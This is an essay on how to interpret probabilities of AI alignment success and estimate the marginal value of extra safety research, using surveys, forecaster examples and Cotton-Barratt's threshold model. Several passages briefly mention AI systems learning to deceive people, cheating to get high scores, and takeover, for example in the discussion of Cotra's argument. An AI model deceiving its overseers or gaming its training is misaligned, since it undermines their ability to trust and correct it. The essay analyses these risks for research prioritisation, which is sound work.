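# The chance that AI alignment succeeds and the value of extra work on it

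## The chance of success and the difference that effort makes

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. It is hard because developers cannot write down everything they want, so they train systems on simpler stand-ins, such as human approval. A system can score well on a stand-in while doing something nobody asked for. This is most worrying for systems more capable than people, because a mistake might be impossible to undo. Alignment success here means that advanced AI systems come to pursue what their developers or users intend in time to avoid catastrophe.

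There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance that AI alignment succeeds. The percentages people give are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something. The best known is p(doom), the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. The term spread from internet forums to newspapers in 2023. Published values range from almost zero to more than 99%. The chance of alignment success is not exactly one minus p(doom), because people could use a well-aligned system to start a ruinous war, and because forecasters mean different things by "doom".

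An estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds is not enough to tell whether more research is worth doing, though many people treat it as if it were. Some researchers have argued, in one form or another, that more research is pointless because alignment will probably fail, and others that it is pointless because alignment will probably succeed.

Both arguments lack an estimate of what more research would change. A student with a 30% chance of passing an exam might gain twenty percentage points from another week of revision, or gain nothing because the exam is in a language the student cannot read. The 30% reflects everything that affects the result, so nobody can work out from it alone how much another week would help.

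### Four quantities

Let E be the effort, measured in researchers' time or money, that the world will put into AI safety if it stays on its present course. We then need separate names for four quantities.

- The no-effort chance, P(0), is the chance of alignment success if nobody did dedicated safety work. It need not be zero, because companies want products that follow instructions and would do some of the work for commercial reasons.
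- The current-effort chance, P(E), is the chance of alignment success if effort stays on its present course.
- The overall forecast is what a person actually predicts, including any growth in effort and any political reaction that the person expects.
- The marginal effect is the change in the chance of success caused by a stated amount of work beyond what people would otherwise do. For an extra amount x on top of E, it is P(E + x) − P(E).

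The marginal effect also differs from the average effect, which is the total change produced by all the work so far divided by the amount of work. The five forecasters below and their numbers are invented.

| Forecaster | P(0) | P(E) | Overall forecast | Gain from 10% more effort than E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2 points |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 50% | 0.1 points |
| Carla | 48% | 50% | 50% | 0.1 points |
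| Dan | 10% | 15% | 50% | 1 point |
| Ella | 75% | 90% | 92% | 1 point |

Ana and Ben agree on all three probabilities but differ by a factor of twenty on the value of extra work. Both think effort E improves the chance of success by 40 points, an average of 4 points for each tenth of it. Ben thinks nearly all of that came from easy discoveries and that few useful ones are still within reach. Ana thinks the field is still finding useful things at half its average rate, so another tenth would add 2 points. Carla expects as little from extra work as Ben does, but because she thinks safety work never mattered much. Dan expects failure on the present course but forecasts a 50% chance of success because he thinks governments will step in. Ella is an optimist. According to the two imagined arguments, neither Dan nor Ella should work on alignment, yet both think a tenth more effort would raise the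 chance of success by one percentage point.

In Dan's row, effort is expected to grow well beyond E. Any work that somebody adds will come on top of that larger amount, where its effect may be bigger or smaller than 1 point, so a marginal effect always needs to be given with its baseline.

Public statements about AI risk often mix the chance of success with the difference that effort makes. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of AI-caused human extinction to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. This is an estimate of the level of risk given the alignment work already done. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, is quoted in the same article as saying that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". His claim is about how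 much extra effort would change the risk, so it is compatible with Dalrymple's estimate.

Confusion between relative and absolute changes adds to the trouble. In the discussion under the forum post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, one participant said that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would each increase the expected value of the future tenfold. Only the second cut would, because it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, which is a gain of a tenth. The participant was still right that the starting point makes no difference here, provided survival is worth the same in either case, because both cuts add nine percentage points to the chance of survival.

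### The coin and the stranger

The same confusion between a level and a difference appears in a dispute about whether AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging", the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle about tiny probabilities and enormous stakes. In his original version, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays five dollars. In a later dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger without a weapon promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal puts the chance of the mugger delivering at one in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 days, compared with the one day the wallet is worth. Because he has promised himself to maximise expected value, Pascal hands the wallet over, though most readers think he should have kept it.

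Critics of AI safety sometimes say that its supporters are falling for a Pascal's mugging, and a common reply is that they can't be, because p(doom) is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, rejected that reply with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for the listener's wallet. The listener thinks the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion", but the stranger points out that the result will affect 10 bajillion people. When the listener objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger answers that it can't be, since the chance of hell is 50%.

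Nobody should find that persuasive. Suppose the stranger has the power he claims with probability q. The coin would have landed heads half the time anyway, so paying him changes the outcome with probability q/2. If the chance of hell were 90% instead, the probability would be 0.9q. That makes the offer almost twice as valuable, but its value is still tiny if q is tiny. Whether the offer is worth taking depends on q, and the 50% chance of hell is no evidence about q.

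Thornley thinks AI safety is not a mugging because an individual's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough. His reasons are that the situation is still open and that almost anyone is about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This argument supports a chance "higher than one in a bajillion", but not much more than that. If each of four people in a chain has a one in ten chance of passing on an influence, it reaches the leader one time in 10,000, and if each has a one in a hundred chance, one time in 100 million. Even then, reaching the leader is not enough to avert a catastrophe.

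Several readers thought that Thornley had misread the reply he was attacking. In the LessWrong comments on *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, one said that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually talking about what a government or society should do, and assume that determined action on that scale could reduce the risk. Thornley accepted this. The unstated premise, that a high risk comes with a high chance of averting it, is fairly safe for the world as a whole but much too doubtful to leave unstated when one person is choosing a career. Another commenter changed the story so that a huge number of actions, each with a tiny effect, together decided how the coin landed. If every action were refused because its effect was negligible, everyone would go to hell. This is a good answer to the mugging charge, although it still depends on the actions adding up to something,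 which is a claim about their marginal effect.

Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, proposed that nobody should dismiss a chance of one in a million or above as "Pascalian", or too small to act on, since people act on chances of that size all the time. Pilots rehearse engine failures, although a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours and one missed rehearsal would very rarely cause a crash. A voter in an election with ten million voters has between a one-in-ten-million and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it, depending on how close the race is. Lewis at one point concludes from a baseline risk of one in ten that efforts to reduce it are not Pascalian, but the coin story shows that this doesn't follow. His examples support his case better, because the rehearsal and the vote both involve a small difference made by one person. Any fixed cut-off also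 depends on the unit of time. A risk of one in 100 per century is the same as a risk of one in 5.2 billion per minute, so the same risk can fall above or below the cut-off.

The stranger in the coin story either helps or does nothing, but a reader of Thornley's post pointed out that people who work on AI risk might also cause the catastrophe. The reader added that most of them believe some respected projects are making things worse, though they disagree about which. Thornley agreed that both chances count. If a project has a three in 100,000 chance of averting disaster and a two in 100,000 chance of causing it, the project lowers the chance of disaster by only one in 100,000, and a modest error in either estimate could mean that it actually raises that chance.

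*When is AI safety research harmful* describes one way that extra safety research could increase risk. Developers may tolerate more risk than is good for everyone else but still refuse to release a system above some limit. If the limit is 10%, a company won't release a system with a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. If safety research then lowers that chance to 9%, the company releases the system, and the world faces a 9% risk from a system that previously posed none. Whether developers behave this way is an empirical question, but the example shows that the marginal effect of safety research can be negative.

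### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists already have a standard method for thinking about margins. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 to help a grant-making organisation choose causes, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. It breaks the good done by one more person or dollar into three factors:

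good done per extra person or dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar)

The factors are, in order, importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much better the world would be without the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem would go away if resources grew by a given percentage. Neglectedness is how much one more person adds relative to the resources already there. The middle terms cancel when the three are multiplied, so the formula is true by definition, and the only difficulty is estimating the factors.

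The inputs in this example are made up. If a forecaster puts the chance of failure on the present course at 50%, solving the whole problem would add 50 percentage points to the chance of success, and each 1% solved would add half a point. If 1,000 people work on the problem, one more person increases resources by 0.1%. If a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of the problem, the newcomer adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 percentage points, or a one in 20,000 chance of making the difference. With 10,000 people already at work, the chance would be one in 200,000.

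*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, scores a 10% chance of completely solving a problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. Since alignment either works or does not, the "percentage solved" is a change in the probability of success. The guide counts only direct effort under neglectedness. Where companies are already doing much of the job for their own reasons, doubling the direct effort will solve less of the problem, and the guide corrects for this under tractability. Its case for favouring neglected problems assumes diminishing returns, because people take the best opportunities first and later workers find less to do. That assumption is a reasonable default for most causes, but it would fail in a field that needs a large team before it can achieve anything.

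In this formula, the probability of failure affects importance. If the forecaster lowers it from 50% to 5% and changes nothing else, one more researcher is worth a tenth as much. The level therefore matters. Someone who works on prioritisation made this point in the discussion under *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, arguing that credible figures would help governments divide budgets between causes and help companies decide how long to delay a release for testing. But whatever convinced the forecaster that failure was unlikely has probably also changed her view of tractability, by an amount that depends on how her beliefs about the difficulty of alignment are distributed.

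Someone who has been given a probability, and has to judge what further work is worth, can proceed in this order:

1. Find out which probability it is: what counts as success or doom, by what date, and with how much effort.
2. Set out beliefs about how much effort alignment needs, and work out from them what a stated addition would change.
3. Check how far near-certainty of success or failure shrinks that change.
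4. Test the arguments, from pessimists and from optimists, that extra work achieves little.
5. Watch for the ordinary human habit of judging an effort by the odds of success.
6. Convert the change into an effect per researcher or per dollar, and subtract the chance of doing harm.
7. Compare the result with other uses of the same time and money, including governance work.

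## Working out which probability someone has stated

People who publish a probability about AI risk rarely give all the details a reader needs to use it. A reader can work out most of the missing details by asking six questions.

- Success at what? Avoiding human extinction is a lower bar than keeping humans in control, and keeping control is a lower bar than making the future go as well as it could.
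- By when? Someone who gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving this century, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, will report a 10% risk for the century.
- Conditional on what? Many forecasters take it for granted that advanced AI arrives, and some that it arrives gradually.
- With how much effort? The forecaster may have in mind no safety work, the present course of work, or however much work people will in fact do.
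- By whom? "Without more safety work" can mean without work by anybody, or without work by one community.
- Counting which reactions? A frightening accident might lead to new laws or a treaty, and a forecaster can include that or leave it out.

The answers about outcome, date and conditions show whether two numbers are about the same event. The answers about effort and reactions show whether a number is closest to the no-effort chance P(0), the current-effort chance P(E) or an overall forecast.

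### The history of one 90%

In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, about why he was fairly optimistic. In the published interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Asya Bergal asked how likely he thought it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research", and added "or something like that". Shah answered "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe". He said 90% felt much too confident for something nobody can predict, but his estimate still felt closer to 90%.

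The number soon appeared with three other wordings. One is in AI Impacts' summary above the transcript, another is in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, by Bergal (2019), and the third is in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* from about five months after the interview.

| Where the 90% appears | What has to go right | Work left out |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the interview | "Things go well" | Safety research by "us", "or something like that" |
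| Summary by AI Impacts | AI does not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" | Further intervention by current longtermists |
| Post by Bergal | AI systems are safe | "Additional intervention", by nobody in particular |
| Shah's newsletter | AI does not cause an existential catastrophe | Further intervention by longtermists |

Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, did much of the work on AI risk in 2019. An AI system is "adversarially optimizing" when it pursues a goal that conflicts with what humans want. If such a system left everyone alive but permanently powerless, that would count as success under the AI Impacts summary but as failure under Shah's newsletter.

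A reader who was collecting risk estimates objected to this in the LessWrong comments on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. If the 90% held for every wording, extinction caused by hostile AI would account for the entire remaining 10%, leaving no chance that AI ruins the future in some other way. The reader thought this implication was much too strong.

Shah replied that the narrow wording, about extinction through adversarial optimisation, was the best of those the reader had listed. He had asked AI Impacts to add a note to the transcript saying that he was only considering AI systems with goals that are not our own. He explained that he expected technical research to matter mainly for this kind of risk, and was more hopeful that people would deal with other kinds through social coordination. So although Bergal's question was broad, her mention of "safety research" made him think of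 the narrower risk that such research addresses.

Even Shah's preferred wording is slightly inaccurate. When pressed, he agreed that a hostile AI could ruin the future without killing everyone, and said that to be consistent he must put the chance of this at 10% or less. That follows only if his 90% already covered such outcomes as well as extinction. He declined to settle on a number for bad outcomes with no hostile AI, such as human values becoming corrupted or frozen. He could imagine saying anything from about 0% to more than 90%, depending on what people's "actual" values are.

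He also warned against taking the 90% too seriously. At another time of day, or with slightly different words, he might have said 80% or 95%, though he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. An 80% chance of success leaves a 20% chance of failure, while 95% leaves 5%, which is a fourfold difference in importance in the importance, tractability and neglectedness formula.

The number also depends heavily on whether it is conditional on a sudden jump in AI ability. Shah told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at about 70%, though he trusted this figure less than his others. For the overall risk to be 10%, the chance of such a jump can be at most one in seven. If the risk without a jump is 5%, the chance of a jump has to be about 8%. Someone who accepted the 70% and 5% figures but thought a jump as likely as not would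 put the overall risk at 37.5%.

Shah's 90% includes the effect of some safety work. He was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to develop gradually, so that researchers would see failures early and properly fix them. As an example, he pointed to the large amount of research that began once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. Some of the fixing he expected is dedicated safety work, which P(0) leaves out, so his P(0) was presumably below 90%. His overall forecast was presumably above 90%, because the 90% excluded further work by longtermists, who were not about to stop. That work could add at most ten percentage points, and the interview doesn't show how much of that he expected.

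### Shah's view in 2026

Shah now leads artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. His most recent long account of his views is an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026. It is a better source for his current views than the 90% figure, which is older.

In the interview he says he sees no "particularly compelling argument" for expecting catastrophic misalignment by default, but he finds it plausible enough to justify significant effort, which is why he works on it. He gives no percentage when he explains this. Wiblin, the interviewer, summarises his position as "plausible but unlikely".

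The baseline has changed since 2019. Wiblin opened by asking why Shah thinks that ordinary alignment techniques, of the kind Google DeepMind and other companies already use, will probably prevent a catastrophe, which is close to asking about P(E). Bergal had asked Shah to leave out safety research by "us", which would have included work by a team like the one he now runs. In Wiblin's question, that team's work is part of the normal course of events. Comparing the two answers to see whether Shah has become more optimistic would therefore mean comparing different quantities.

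The same problem affects Wiblin's contrast between Shah and his colleagues. He writes that most people in AI safety expect AI systems to end up with catastrophically different goals "without a massive effort", and that Shah disagrees. It is hard to tell how much they disagree, because someone could expect disaster without a massive effort and still expect success on the present course, if they thought the present course would turn into a massive effort.

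Shah still expects people to see many of the problems in advance and work on them before they become catastrophic. He doesn't take much comfort from how well current models behave, because his worry has been about systems whose arguments and reasoning humans can't follow, and he thinks current systems aren't like that yet.

### Leaving out the response, or counting it

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* has its condition in the title. Cotra argues that takeover is the likely result if companies race to train a very capable system with human feedback on many kinds of task, while taking only basic safety measures. Since companies would take most of those measures anyway to make a usable product, her argument is about something close to P(0). Shortening it to "Cotra thinks takeover is likely" wrongly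 turns it into an overall forecast.

Shah's reply to this argument, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is also about what happens by default. He agrees that inaccurate feedback could easily teach AI systems to deceive people. But he expects companies to train them on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so the natural prediction is a system that cheats to get a high score within that time. Taking over the world would require much longer-term aims. He can't rule out that short-term cheating would develop into such aims, but he doesn't think people should expect it. Neither argument shows how much a countermeasure would help. Someone who accepted all of Cotra's argument might still think that an easy fix would prevent the takeover, and would then put a very high value on finding it.

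In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten. This is an overall forecast, because he allowed for people taking such risks more seriously as the risks grow. It covers only those hundred years, and an EA Forum commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* pointed out that Ord gave advanced AI a substantial chance of arriving later.

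An invented example shows why it matters whether a forecaster counts the response. Suppose the risk is 30% if effort stays on its present course, and there is an even chance that an alarming event provokes a response that cuts it to 10%. A forecast that counts the possible response is 20%. A government that read this as the risk on the present course would underestimate that risk by a third. If the government relaxed as a result and the response never came, the risk would be 30%.

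Few people give more than one of these numbers, but Ryan Greenblatt has published separate risk estimates for different levels of effort. Paul Christiano, interviewed in the same series as Shah, gave his 10% estimate and then guessed how far concerted effort could lower it.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys help by asking everyone the same question, though respondents often interpret it differently. The largest is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable AI system given a slightly wrong objective will deliver what people asked for instead of what they wanted. AI Impacts then asked them three separate questions about this problem.

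54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But opinion was almost evenly split on the value of working on it today compared with other problems in AI, with 31% saying more valuable, 30% less valuable and 39% about the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for the 2022 survey.

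Respondents who thought a problem important but no better to work on than others may have thought that it was too hard to make progress on, or that it was too early to start. The economist Robin Hanson thought it was too early for most of the work on AI risk, in another of the interviews that Shah's newsletter covers. He thought it worth having perhaps a hundred people on the problem and saving most of the effort until there was a concrete design to work with. The answers about value come closer to estimating a marginal effect than any probability of doom does, but they only rank alignment against other AI problems.

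On a further question, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it currently has. This can be consistent with their other answers, because AI Impacts defined safety research broadly enough to include work on bias and public policy. Someone could easily want more of all that without thinking that Russell's problem is the best one in AI to work on.

The same survey shows how much wording can affect the probabilities people give. AI Impacts asked one group for the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the chance that this happens because humans are unable to control advanced AI. That is a narrower event, so it can't be more likely, yet the median was 10%. A third group, given a limit of 100 years, had a median of 5%. None of the three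 questions specified how much safety work to assume, so the answers are best read as overall forecasts.

For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did not do enough technical safety research. The second was how likely the same loss is because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

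Bensinger defined "enough" by telling respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that put a "huge civilizational effort" into the problem, such as ten thousand top researchers working for 200 years before AGI. An answer to the first question is therefore roughly the chance of success given that effort minus the overall forecast, where "success" means that the future keeps most of its value. This difference is an upper limit on what technical research could add. Ten thousand people working for 200 years is two million researcher-years, so a gain of 20 percentage points averages one in ten million per researcher-year. The first few thousand extra researcher-years might each add far more than that, but the survey had no question about them.

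Respondents still read the first question in different ways. One, who answered 15% and 30%, assumed the researchers would hand a blueprint to whoever was building AGI, and would have doubled the first answer if the researchers had been building the system themselves. Another answered 50% but imagined research "much better" than today's, which is far less than Bensinger had described. A third answered 20% and 90%, because technical research was necessary but many other things were needed too. This respondent was very pessimistic about the outcome and expected even an enormous technical effort to prevent only a small part of the risk.

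Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came closest to asking for two of the quantities side by side. In August 2020 they surveyed 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. One of the three explained in the EA Forum comments on Bensinger's results that they had asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, and then for the same probability if longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists put no further work or money into AI safety and governance. Shah's 90% assumes almost the same condition. Someone who answered 10% and then 15% would be saying that all future work by those communities lowers the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points.

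The median answer to the first of these questions was 10%. The question covered deliberate misuse of AI as well as misalignment, so the answer should have been higher than the 30% in Bensinger's survey. The difference may be partly due to who replied. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a notably pessimistic group, compared with 1 of 43 in Clarke and colleagues' survey. Bensinger also noticed that Clarke and colleagues offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

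Two newer surveys cover priorities more directly. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists scored areas of AI reliability and security research out of five for importance and tractability. Oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example, scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability. Multiplying the two gives a "promise" score of 19.7 out of 25. These scores help in choosing between research areas, but they leave out neglectedness and can't be converted into a change in the chance of success.

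*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The question wasn't limited to AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of things like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and added that permanent disempowerment might not be bad.

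The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 to +2. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, while takeover by humans using AI averaged +0.78. Respondents therefore leaned slightly against more resources for the problem that alignment research addresses, even though they saw a high risk. The lean came almost entirely from those who expected AGI after 2032. A commenter suspected that some respondents had assumed a growing budget and others a fixed one, where more for one problem means less for another. The −0.14 average is therefore weak evidence that anyone thinks more alignment work would achieve nothing.

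### Two people who both say 90%

In the 2019 discussion, Shah said his estimate was very different from the philosopher Will MacAskill's, but he expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a random safety researcher who, like him, had said 90%. An example with two invented forecasters shows how people can give the same number and still agree on little.

Farid and Gita both put P(E), the chance of success on the present course, at 90%. Farid's P(0) is 89%, because he thinks companies would solve nearly all of the problem in order to sell their products. Gita's P(0) is 50%. If all dedicated safety work were cancelled, Farid would expect the chance of success to fall by one percentage point, and Gita would expect it to fall by 40. If the present course amounts to 10,000 researcher-years, the average year has a one in a million chance of making the difference according to Farid, and one in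 25,000 according to Gita.

These are averages over the work already planned, and the ranking can reverse for additional work. Gita may believe that the planned research will produce every useful result and that the last 10% of risk can't be removed, so another 1,000 researcher-years would add almost nothing. Farid may believe that the field has worked on the wrong problems and that 1,000 researcher-years on the right one would halve the remaining risk, a gain of five percentage points. To find out whether the ranking reverses, someone would have to ask each of them how much work they think alignment needs and how sure they are.

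## From how hard alignment might be to what extra work adds

Someone who can estimate how much work alignment needs, and say how sure they are, can calculate what extra work would add. Owen Cotton-Barratt described a simple way to do this in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014). He considered one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values.

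### The threshold model

Cotton-Barratt assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D. Work achieves nothing until it totals D, at which point the problem is completely solved. For alignment, we can measure D in researcher-years. Alignment succeeds if z, the total researcher-years spent on it by the time advanced AI arrives, is at least D.

If we knew D, the chance of success would jump from 0 to 100% when z reached D. We don't know D, so we need a difficulty distribution, which describes how likely a person thinks each possible value of D is. The chance of success is the probability, under that distribution, that D is at or below z. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that D is 50,000 researcher-years or less should give 50,000 researcher-years a 40% chance of being enough.

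Extra work changes the outcome only if D lies between the old total and the new one. One more researcher-year therefore raises the chance of success by the probability we assign to D falling within that researcher-year, which is the density of belief at z.

To get numbers, we need a shape for the distribution. Someone with little idea of the scale of D might think it as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. A belief like this, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is log-uniform. Suppose it runs from x, the smallest plausible difficulty, to y, the largest. (In the earlier definition of the marginal effect, x stood for an amount of extra work.) The chance of success is how far z has got from x towards y, measured in ratios:

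chance of success = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

The gain from one more researcher-year is the slope of this curve, which we find by differentiating with respect to z:

gain per extra researcher-year = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

Suppose a forecaster, Hana, thinks D is between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years. This range covers four tenfold steps, and she gives each a 25% probability.

| Total effort | Chance of success | Gain from doubling the effort | Chance that one more researcher-year makes the difference |
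|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 7.5 points | 1 in 92,000 |
| 1 million | 75% | 7.5 points | 1 in 9.2 million |

Doubling the effort adds the same amount in both rows, but it takes 10,000 researcher-years in the first and a million in the second. One researcher-year therefore adds a hundredth as much in the second row. The factor 1/z here is the neglectedness factor in the importance, tractability and neglectedness formula.

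In the table, extra work is worth less in the rows where success is more likely, but only because total effort is higher in those rows. Suppose another forecaster, Ivan, thinks that D lies between 10 and 100,000, a range as wide as Hana's. If the world spends 10,000 researcher-years, Hana puts the chance of success at 25% and Ivan puts it at 75%. Yet they agree that one more researcher-year has a 1 in 92,000 chance of turning failure into success.

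This agreement depends on the total effort being inside both ranges and on the ranges having sharp ends. A belief that tails off gradually gives an S-shaped curve, on which extra effort adds less as success or failure becomes nearly certain.

All of these chances apply before any work has been done. If people have already spent 10,000 researcher-years and would have noticed a solution, Hana knows that D is above 10,000. She should drop the lowest quarter of her range and spread her belief over the other three tenfold steps. Cotton-Barratt makes this correction by replacing ln(y/x) in the second formula with ln(y/z). Another doubling of the work now adds 10 percentage points to her chance of success instead of 7.5. If a million researcher-years had failed, only one tenfold step would be left, and a doubling would add 30 points.

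Cotton-Barratt compared the log-uniform distribution with a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed the Pareto distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. After z units of failed work, it gives each extra unit a chance of success of α/z, where α controls how quickly very large difficulties become unlikely. Under both distributions, therefore, each extra unit is worth less in proportion to the work already done. Cotton-Barratt preferred the log-uniform distribution partly because people can more easily guess the largest plausible difficulty than a value for α.

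One objection to both is that nobody expects an extra researcher-year today to complete the work today. Cotton-Barratt accepted this but thought it mattered little for decisions. Work done today also adds to the total at the deadline, and may then determine whether alignment succeeds, provided other people would not have done it anyway.

### How sure the forecaster is

The width of the range strongly affects the answer. Suppose the total effort will be 100,000 researcher-years, and three forecasters each put the chance of success at 50% but differ in how uncertain they are about D.

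| Range of difficulty | Tenfold steps | Gain from doubling the effort | Chance that one more researcher-year makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 15 points | 1 in 460,000 |
| 1,000 to 10 million | 4 | 7.5 points | 1 in 920,000 |
| 100 to 100 million | 6 | 5 points | 1 in 1.4 million |

The forecaster in the top row expects three times as much benefit from extra work as the one in the bottom row, because she puts more probability on alignment needing about as much work as the present course will provide.

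Cotton-Barratt suggested a rough test: someone who is really unsure of a problem's difficulty should put no more than 30% of their belief in any tenfold range. The forecaster in the top row fails because she puts 50% in each tenfold step. For anyone who passes and whose belief is spread roughly evenly around the present course, doubling the work should add at most about 9 percentage points to the chance of success.

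This also helps to explain why Ana and Ben expected different gains from a tenth more effort, 2 points and 0.1 points, though both gave P(0) as 10% and P(E) as 50%. Ana's numbers fit a 10% chance that alignment needs no dedicated work, with the other 90% spread log-uniformly from about 0.15 to 11 times E. That puts almost half of her probability within a single tenfold range, so she is claiming to know quite a lot about how hard alignment is. Ben must think that D is very unlikely to be just above E. In his view, either the present course will be enough, alignment needs far more work, or no amount of work will do.

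The researcher Fin Moorhouse used the same model to warn against relying on a single figure for D. He had sometimes heard people argue that because the world is not quite on track to solve some problem, and a determined push would solve it, nearly all the value of solving it depends on that push. Suppose someone's best guess is that alignment needs 150,000 researcher-years and the world will put in 100,000. If the guess were certain to be right, doubling the effort would raise the chance of success from 0 to 100%. If 150,000 is only the middle of a range from 1,500 to 15 million, doubling the effort raises the chance from about 46% to 53%.

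Moorhouse didn't think people make this mistake explicitly, since nearly everyone admits that the problem might be solved without them or remain unsolved despite them. But he thought they still tend to overestimate how likely their own community is to make the difference. He recommended "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that you probably won't make the difference but thinking the small chance that you will is enough to justify the work. Whether that chance is enough depends on what else you could do with your time, which the threshold model leaves out.

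He also found that multiplying average importance by average tractability can be misleading. Suppose a box is equally likely to contain a puzzle worth $1,000 that almost nobody can solve in an hour or a puzzle worth $1 that almost anybody can. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about one half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth about $250. It is actually worth about $1, because the $1,000 puzzle is the one you almost certainly can't solve. Someone who thinks AI is most dangerous where alignment is hardest should therefore be careful about multiplying the two averages.

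### Olah's diagram

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew the best-known picture of how hard different groups think alignment might be. The horizontal axis runs from "trivial", through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to "impossible". P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Curves above the axis show how likely each group thinks each level of difficulty is.

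In a forum discussion, Olah said that people at Anthropic disagreed widely but averaged out to something close to "a uniform prior over possibilities". He thought it was easiest to "grab probability mass" in the more optimistic worlds, for example by raising the chance of success from 20% to 30%. The threshold model supports this, since on Hana's original range, going from 20% to 30% takes about 9,500 more researcher-years, while going from 70% to 80% takes about 950,000. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* builds a more detailed scale on the same idea, that research raises the chance of a good outcome by dealing with progressively harder cases.

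Extra effort has no effect at the two ends of the diagram. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into optimistic scenarios, where existing techniques are largely sufficient; pessimistic ones, where the problem is essentially unsolvable; and intermediate ones, where success takes substantial scientific and engineering effort. Anthropic expected its safety research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenarios. If someone gave each group a one-third probability and spread the intermediate third over Hana's range, doubling the effort would add 2.5 percentage points instead of 7.5, and even unlimited work could not raise the chance of success above 67%.

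Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, discussed the diagram in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He wrote that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, alignment is no harder than the steam engine, and he expected them to manage that. But he thought alignment could well be as hard as Apollo, and saw little evidence to rule this out. He was somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thought it could be close.

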